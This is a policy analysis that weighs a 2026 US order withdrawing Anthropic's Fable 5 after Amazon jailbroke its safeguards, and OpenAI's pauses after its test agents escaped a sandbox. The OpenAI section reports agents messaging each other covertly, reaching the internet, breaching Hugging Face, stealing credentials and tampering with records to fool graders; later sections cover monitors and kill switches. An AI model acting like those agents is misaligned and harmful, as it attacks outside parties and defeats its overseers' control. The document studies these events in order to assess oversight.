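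Keeping a powerful hacking tool away from hostile states and criminals is a legitimate aim. Critics suspected another motive, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. A federal judge later found that the Pentagon had blacklisted the company in retaliation, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, although an appeals court upheld a parallel exclusion. That dispute involved a different department and a different law. White House adviser David Sacks said the two matters were separate, and nobody has produced evidence that spite drove the June order.

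The order's aim therefore passes the test, but the department's legal power to apply the order to ordinary users is doubtful. A customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike the order down, and the department withdrew the order a week later. Proof that a foreign intelligence service was using the models, or was about to, would greatly strengthen the second legal ground, but it would still not explain a licence requirement for Canadians.

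### Evidence

Officials had to decide with much less information than anyone has now.

| Question | Known on 12 June | Learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Did the technique work? | Amazon had documented it, and a White House official said they had run the findings past the NSA | Anthropic confirmed that it worked |
| Could other models do the same? | Anthropic said so | Anthropic named eight other models that could write the same exploit demonstration |
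| Did it unlock the model's most dangerous abilities? | Officials thought so and Anthropic denied it | Anthropic's review found that it had not, and some officials reportedly came to see the key document as misleading |
| How strong were the safeguards? | Outside testers had found no jailbreak that removed them all, but one was making progress | Government testers called them extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic |

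The government could build much of its case from Anthropic's own words. In the launch announcement, the company warned that without safeguards Fable 5 could be misused "to cause serious damage", so the argument for releasing it to the public depended entirely on the safeguards. Within two days of the release, Amazon, a major partner, had got past them. In brief testing before launch, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that removes the safeguards altogether. An official could reasonably infer that someone less friendly than Amazon would soon get further, even if the first flaws the model found were trivial. There was evidence for that inference, and three days of public use were too few to disprove it.

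But it could be tested, and the results so far count against it. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests, which leaves a margin between what the model refuses and what is dangerous. The company found that Amazon's technique bypassed the safeguards only for requests within this margin. Older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. On these results, the jailbreak gave an attacker no capability gain.

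The best outside support comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research and concluded that the model had done ordinary defensive work. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she noted that the researchers had needed a manual, multi-step process to get the result. But Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a tester chosen by both sides. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, which shows what many practitioners believed but does not replace a test.

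S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI thought highly of even the original safeguards. Kessler and Anthropic could both be right if CAISI had warned about what the model could do without safeguards. If CAISI had evaluated the safeguards before the order and found them strong, the order went against the findings of the department's own experts. The government has not published the evaluation or its date.

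An order against one company also needs a reason for treating that company differently. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level Mythos set. That reason is sound if the government was worried about the underlying model, but not if it was worried about what the jailbreak had produced, because models it left alone could produce the same output. Jassy had told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other laboratories.

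On 12 June the evidence was enough for a short, narrow measure, because Amazon had demonstrated the technique and Anthropic could repeat it. An open-ended withdrawal needed a full risk assessment that included independent tests and Anthropic's reply, and nobody has shown that such an assessment existed. The NSA's findings could change this verdict. If the agency only confirmed that the technique worked, it added little, but if it used the technique to reach abilities that no other public model had, the government's alarm was justified. Christakis points out that *The New York Times* reported the agency had no part in the decision.

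### Suitability

Whether the order reduced the danger depends on which danger officials had in mind. Attackers who wanted the kind of help Amazon had obtained could switch to GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 the same evening, so the order gave hardly any protection against them. If officials feared that somebody would soon unlock the full hacking ability behind Fable 5's safeguards, the order worked very well, because the model ran only on servers controlled by Anthropic and its cloud partners, and within five hours no outsider could reach it.

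The order barred foreigners from using Fable 5, so its wording allowed an American criminal to use the model but not a French or British engineer who protects a power company. In practice it also stopped domestic attackers, but only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans.

The order also gave the government leverage. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and promised closer cooperation. Officials can fairly say that the pressure produced a fix, but Anthropic might have built the same classifier if the government had given it a deadline and left the model running.

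The case for including Mythos 5 is much weaker. Its cybersecurity safeguards were already lifted for the organisations allowed to use it, so a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. Only the worry about who had access could justify stopping Mythos 5, and the government could have dealt with that by removing the suspected organisation's access.

Stopping Mythos 5 also took a tool away from defenders. In *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Axios describes allies whose cyber capabilities were "stunted by the loss". The EU won access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some defenders may have lost less. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, and it had described Mythos 5 as comparable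 to, or somewhat stronger than, the Mythos Preview that Glasswing members already had.

Testers abroad also lost access. Chatham House argues that excluding non-US safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. AISI was the only tester Anthropic had named as making progress towards a universal jailbreak, so the order cut off the people most likely to show whether the government's fear was justified. As written, the order also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might have helped with the repair. Lutnick did not exempt them until 26 June, and then just for Mythos 5.

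Maldonado adds that a restriction can push users towards foreign or open-weight models that no American authority can repair, monitor or switch off. Anthropic had begun keeping Fable 5 conversations for 30 days so that it could spot attacks, but an attacker who moved to a private copy of an open-weight model left no such record.

Courts require little at this step, so the order against Fable 5 would pass. The order against Mythos 5 probably should not, because it took the model away from vetted defenders and the jailbreak did not justify doing so. That conclusion would change if a hostile group were confirmed to have broken in and there were no way to remove that group alone.

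### Necessity

The government says it tried a milder measure first. A senior White House official told Politico, in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), that the administration had spent hours begging the company to cooperate and used export controls only as "a last resort". By this account, officials urged Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily and repair it with the government's help. Amodei defended the safeguards, asked for more time and information, and did not promise to withdraw the model. Bessent then told him that he was making a "bad decision". Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic had compared the dangers of its technology to those of a nuclear bomb, but now seemed unwilling to pause for a known fault.

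People close to Anthropic deny most of this. One told Politico that there had been no begging or asking, only a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat.

Both sides accept that the government wanted the model offline that day and that Amodei did not agree to it. They disagree about whether Anthropic refused a milder option. Officials demanded that Anthropic "fix or remove" the model, but nobody could train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes. Anthropic announced the classifier that settled the dispute two and a half weeks later. Unless officials would have accepted a temporary repair, they were in effect asking for full withdrawal, and declining that does not mean Anthropic rejected a milder option.

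Several milder measures were available in principle:

- *Private disclosure with a deadline.* Amazon had already told Anthropic about the technique. The government could have added whatever else it knew and given the company until Monday. This carried some risk, since others might find the same technique over the weekend.
- *A rough filter at once and a better one later.* Fable 5 already passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, because Anthropic was unsure how to separate the dangerous ones. It could probably have treated a wide range of security-related programming requests the same way within a day or so. Many programmers would have been annoyed, but everybody else would have kept the model.
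- *An exception for vetted users.* The one in the settlement took two weeks to negotiate, but the government had approved 111 organisations before the order, and the first letter could have exempted those it still trusted, along with their foreign employees.
- *A licence requirement for particular countries.* This would have matched the rule on military intelligence. Anthropic said it already kept users in hostile countries out, so it might have added little.

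Under the strict version of the necessity test, the government could reject a filter as slightly less effective than withdrawal only if the government's aim was zero risk. If the aim was to leave attackers no better off than they would be with other tools, Anthropic's results suggest that Fable 5 already met that aim before the repair.

Officials also seem not to have checked what effect their wording would have. They may have been content with a worldwide withdrawal, as Christakis believes. If so, they needed to justify stopping the model for everyone, not only for foreigners.

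The order clearly fails the necessity test for Mythos 5, because the model's users were known organisations that the government could have approved or excluded one by one. It probably fails for Fable 5 too, but a record of the calls could change that verdict. If officials offered to accept a temporary filter and Anthropic refused, the government had good reason to go further that evening, though not to leave the model offline for 18 days.

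### Balancing

The harm done by the withdrawal is hard to estimate because nobody has published a count of the people affected. Anthropic complained that the government had recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure includes everyone who could have used it, whether or not they depended on it. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few organisations can have built essential services on it, and Opus 4.8 was still available. The losses that Italian programmers suffered in 2023, when they could not use ChatGPT at all, are therefore a poor guide.

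Some users were hit harder. Maldonado reports that British lawmakers spoke of hospitals, companies and researchers who were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable, though she gives no example of an injured patient. According to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, Legion said in its lawsuit that every day without the model eroded its ability to survive. Legion was seeking an injunction, so it had reason to describe the harm that strongly. Some harm also outlasted the order, because the new classifier blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did.

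The government feared harm on a different scale. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, on the day the controls ended, the CIA director compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. With so much at stake, even a small chance that Fable 5's safeguards would collapse could outweigh a few days' inconvenience. But the order could prevent only the harm that attackers could not do with other tools.

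Nobody has figures good enough for an expected-value calculation, but Alexy's scale shows roughly how the balance changed. The table assumes that the feared attack was serious (4) and that the interference with users was certain.

| Situation | Interference with users | Reliability of the evidence | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June, if the NSA's check made a serious danger plausible | Light (1) | ½ | ½ | The order passes |
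| 12 June, if the check showed only that the technique worked | Light (1) | ¼ | 1 | Tie, so officials may choose |
| Late June, after the comparison with other models | Moderate (2) | ¼ | 2 | The order fails |

The interference is rated moderate in the last row because users had by then been without the model for two weeks, and defenders without Mythos 5. A reader who rates the loss as light in every row would get a tie there too. On balancing alone, pausing Fable 5 for a few days of testing would have been defensible, but the government's case weakened each day that the tests failed to confirm its fear.

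This leaves out the effect on trust abroad, which may be the largest harm and is the hardest to measure. French politicians from Jordan Bardella on the right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left treated the withdrawal as proof that their country depended on Washington, and a spokesperson for the European Commission said it showed the need for technological sovereignty. Chatham House thinks the policy's unpredictability sends confusing signals to markets. Maldonado expects careful customers to divide their work among several suppliers and to hesitate before relying on the most capable American models. Using several suppliers also has a benefit, because a hospital that can switch models is better protected against the next failure.

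Some of the damage blamed on the order may have other causes. In September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access for testing, although it did give access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency did not have the model either. No export control was in force by then. The June order may have made Anthropic cautious about foreign access, but the company could also have had commercial or technical reasons.

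The balance therefore favours the government at first, at least for Fable 5, but shifts against it within a week or two. It would shift sooner if there were evidence that patients came to harm, and back in the government's favour if there were evidence that attackers had tried to use the jailbreak during those 18 days.

### Procedure

The need for speed excuses some of the government's procedure. Officials who believed an attack was possible that night did not have to hold a formal hearing first, and they spoke to Amodei three times before sending the letter. "Is informed" letters are normally private, and publishing the details of a jailbreak would have helped attackers. Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department three days after the order, and by late June the two sides were talking every day. Eighteen days is also quick compared with the 100 days it took to return the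 Boeing 787 to service.

None of this explains why the letter gave no reasons. The government could have given them in a confidential annex without telling attackers anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, so the calls on 12 June were a poor substitute for a hearing. The public learned of the order from Anthropic, and the Commerce Department did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions that night, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

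Nobody outside the small group that made the decision had to confirm it. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and were not required to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences. Imposing this restriction therefore took less review than granting an exception to it would have.

On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which tests the department had relied on, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received a chance to fix the fault, what would bring the model back, and who would decide. The order itself should have included nearly all of this information.

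The lack of conditions for restoring access probably caused the most delay. Press accounts said officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls that standard unattainable in practice, and Anthropic had said much the same when it released the model. If that was the condition, the government eventually dropped it, since the new classifier still misses a small fraction of attempts. Fable 5 might have returned sooner if the government had set an achievable target on the first day, such as a named tester failing to repeat Amazon's result.

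Lutnick's letter of 30 June filled only part of the gap. It recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the exact terms are undisclosed and that the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. The department set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Customers who had lost access to the model had no say in these arrangements.

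The order fails this step more clearly than any other. The government could have set an expiry date and a test for restoring the models, and given its reasons in a confidential annex. This would have taken perhaps an hour to write and would not have delayed the withdrawal. If the government privately gave Anthropic written evidence or conditions during the talks, the failure was less serious for the company, but not for its users.

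Other developers know little more about what would prompt such an order. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate with a voluntary testing scheme, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools" at its disposal to limit the spread of their models. He did not say what evidence would lead the bureau to use them.

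## The 2026 OpenAI agent incident and training pauses, tested step by step

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Officials had stopped Fable 5 in June because they feared harm, but in this case the harm happened before any pause. OpenAI had let its tests continue despite several warnings. This section therefore applies the proportionality test first to that failure to act, and then to two pauses that mainly affected models nobody outside the company was using.

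### How the agents got out

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its newest models could attack software, so it switched off some of the safeguards in the versions its customers use. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the evaluation has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and the agents began looking for ways to cheat.

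The agents left each other messages on an internal server and, from 8 July, used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's live systems, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use from about 9 July, also took part.

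OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Perez cites their findings that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI thinks the agents were trying to get the solutions to their tasks, while METR and Redwood thought they were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored them worked.

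Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned who was behind the intrusion when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

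| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Testing went on |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was "not required" |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the internal server | Took the server offline, closed the known gaps and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July |
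| 19–20 July | A new alert led to credentials stolen from Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and, by 25 July, all training and use of the research model |

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of incidents besides the breach, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In some, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

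### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI first halted the use of its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then decided job by job what could resume. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had taken a larger step, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

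On 20 September another research model got past the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and having its own testers attack the system again. A Chinese news report, 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), adds that ChatGPT and the API kept running, and that OpenAI would abandon the training run in question and start a new one. The company resumed training on 1 October, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*.

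Frontier training has since run without internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November, sets out safeguards for each stage from research to release, including a way to halt a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the 35 seconds run from the decision to intervene, and that the system also stops model output if the system itself fails.

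A design that stops everything when it breaks will cause some needless halts. These are acceptable in a research cluster, where a halt sets work back a few hours, but would be dangerous in a hospital that relies on the model to pick out urgent scans.

### The decision not to stop in June

OpenAI's staff had specific grounds for suspicion on 27 June, because they could see that the agents were using the internal server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The staff may have thought this normal, since the purpose of the evaluation was to make agents attack things, and the agents had not yet harmed an outsider.

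But a stop would have cost very little. Suppose, using invented figures, that halting the evaluation for a week would have cost OpenAI $2 million and removed all risk of a breach that would do $50 million of damage to another company. The halt is then worthwhile if the chance of a breach exceeds 4 per cent, even counting OpenAI's own loss in full. An outside official could leave that loss out, because OpenAI created the danger, and would then have almost no losses to weigh against the benefit of stopping.

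OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. But much of the case for stopping in June does not depend on hindsight, because the staff already knew that the evaluation had no users.

On 5 July the company chose a narrow measure. It closed the gaps it had found, removed a password that many research jobs shared, and restarted the tests two days later. Within another day, agents had found a different way out. Closing one known gap seldom works against agents that will try every other one. OpenAI says that when the leaders responsible for incident response approved the restart, they did not know how significant the message board was.

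A faster switch would have made no difference in June, because someone looked at the alert and decided not to use a switch. A rule that OpenAI announced in August is more relevant. Staff are expected to pause an activity if OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof, which is sensible when a pause causes little disruption. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company was testing its own system on an incident it had already studied.

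### Why an unreleased model needs less proof

Hospitals and programmers can't depend on a model that has never been released, so stopping it does almost no harm to other people at first. Harm to third parties makes up most of the case against withdrawing a public model, so weaker evidence can justify stopping an unreleased one.

| Measure | Who bears the cost | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
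| Stopping one internal evaluation | The researchers who wanted the result | An alert like the one on 27 June |
| Pausing training and tool use for the most capable internal models for two weeks | Mainly the developer | Agents in control of an internal server, or an actual escape |
| Withdrawing a released model | Everyone who relies on it | Signs that the released version also breaks out with its safeguards on, and that milder limits would not prevent it |

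The developer's own losses can be large. OpenAI says that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", although it gives no total. It also estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company that pauses alone may also fall behind its competitors. An official should give these losses little weight when the developer's systems have just attacked someone, but more when stopping a careful developer because of another company's accident.

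A long pause also harms the public by delaying better models, including for the security staff who would use them for defence. It also stops research that might make the models safer. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which was a good way to limit that loss. These effects hardly matter over two weeks, but a pause that lasted a year or covered every laboratory would need much stronger evidence than the June alert.

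### Whether to withdraw GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6, a released model, played more than a trivial part in the attack, as one GPT-5.6 agent copied rows from a private Hugging Face dataset into a public one. Someone could reasonably have asked whether OpenAI should withdraw the model from customers.

Withdrawal would still have been disproportionate on the evidence so far. The attack came from an internal test, and the version customers use has safeguards that the tested version lacked. In OpenAI's later experiments, the instructions and software around the model in its products cut its tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary, and an independent tester should repeat them.

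Withdrawing the model would do far more harm than it prevented, even if they are too optimistic. Suppose customers' agents accounted for a tenth of the $50 million danger, and a week without the model would cost its users $500 million. Withdrawal would then prevent at most $5 million of harm, even if a breach were certain. The danger would have to be a hundred times greater for the harm prevented to equal the cost to users. Evidence that customers' agents had broken out in the same way could change this, since the same model runs for many customers at once.

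OpenAI could take milder steps for its customers instead, such as searching their logs for similar behaviour or switching on the reviewing model for everyone who lets an agent run code. It also had to deal with harm from the agents that halting a model would not undo, such as stolen passwords. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, 华尔街见闻 reports.

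### Whether the pauses went far enough

Both pauses were suitable, because an agent can act only while it is running. But a company can be sure it has stopped a model only if it knows where all the copies are, and the first pause took longer to carry out than it should have. OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 20 July, reported on 23 July that it had shut down the research model's whole family, and then found one more version running on 29 July.

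Kahn takes the September escape as a sign that the August improvements were insufficient. That is fair about containment, but detection had improved a great deal. In July the agents were on the internet for twelve days before OpenAI connected them with the attack. In September, according to 千龙网, an alert came within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI called the September incident less severe.

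This comparison needs caution for two reasons. First, Transluce, an independent research group, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, which would mean more happened than OpenAI reported. Second, a quick alert helps only if the stop works, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

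The August measures were probably too narrow. OpenAI had left a few connections open, for example for logging and identity checks. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026) reports that when OpenAI later had its own agents attack the training environment, they found some limited route to the internet through almost all of these connections. Running that exercise before resuming training in August might have prevented the September escape.

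Training offline is less restrictive than not training at all, so a complete pause was necessary only until the offline environment was ready. OpenAI could object that some research needs the internet and that it could not have rebuilt its systems in a few days in July. That objection justifies a gradual return for the less capable models, but it is a weaker argument for letting the most capable ones train with connections that nobody had yet properly tested by attacking them.

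### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have covered the July breach?

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives probably would not have applied, because it excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place "in a controlled environment", simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find an AI system's faults.

The government could argue that OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet on 8 July, since Hugging Face's servers were never part of any test. This reading fits the purpose of the bill better, because the exclusion exists to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely, not to let them ignore an attack on a third party.

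OpenAI could rely on the other half of the phrase, "other structured testing". The bill does not define this term or require a controlled environment for it, and the agents were still working on their assigned tasks when they broke in. A court might read the controlled-environment requirement into both terms, but the bill states it for only one.

The government would face a second obstacle even if it won that argument. The bill covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earned enough from it the previous year to pass the revenue threshold. The research model behind most of the attack had no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. A court could avoid the revenue problem by treating ChatGPT as one continuing technology, but the research model was not part of ChatGPT. Read literally, the revenue test excludes every new model when people know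 least about it.

It is also unclear which kind of incident this was. The damage OpenAI describes would be hard to value at $100 million. It was not clearly a loss-of-control scenario either, because the agents arguably pursued the intended goal by forbidden means. The government could reply that the bill's examples include changing safety restrictions without permission. Some agents also tampered with their records, which sounds like concealment, but OpenAI found that they were mostly trying to fool the automatic graders, not human reviewers.

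An order would in any case have come too late to protect Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. The September escape might be easier to cover because it happened during training, which is not obviously a test. Congress could close the main gaps by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment and by covering every highly capable model that a large developer runs, whether or not the developer sells access to it.

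### Can a developer judge its own pause?

OpenAI deserves some credit for both pauses. No authority ordered them, and the company accepted delays it could have avoided. It also published the embarrassing fact that its own staff had advised against stopping.

OpenAI's rival Anthropic reached a different conclusion. Days before the August announcement, it had argued that its safeguards were good enough to make a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic had its own incidents, after which it paused some work and then resumed most of it, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. Both decisions may have been right, since the incidents differed. But both companies are preparing to go public, and neither needed anyone's agreement to continue.

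OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves the decision inside the company. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. For models at the highest risk level, called Critical, the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. The promise is voluntary, and OpenAI writes the standards that end the halt. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the July agents might already have reached the Critical level. OpenAI first gave that rating to a different model, Astra, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

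Outside investigators help only if they are allowed to examine the relevant events. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the June advice to continue, which is the decision that most needs an independent opinion. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not publish its full account of the new defences until 23 October. That same week, METR and Redwood said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

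Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". OpenAI has taken some steps towards this. In November it began admitting assessors from METR, Transluce and two other organisations under a scheme described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has also asked governments to set safety requirements for developers. However, the assessment scheme is a pilot that OpenAI could end.

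A developer is easier to trust with starting a pause than with ending one, because an unnecessary pause mostly harms the developer, while restarting too early may hurt other people. Any security engineer on duty should therefore be able to halt a run, but restarting after an escape should require the agreement of an assessor whom the developer cannot overrule. The delay would harm almost nobody, because the models have no users. In September, the assessor would have tried to break out of the repaired environment before 1 October and published the result, or at least a summary that did not help attackers.
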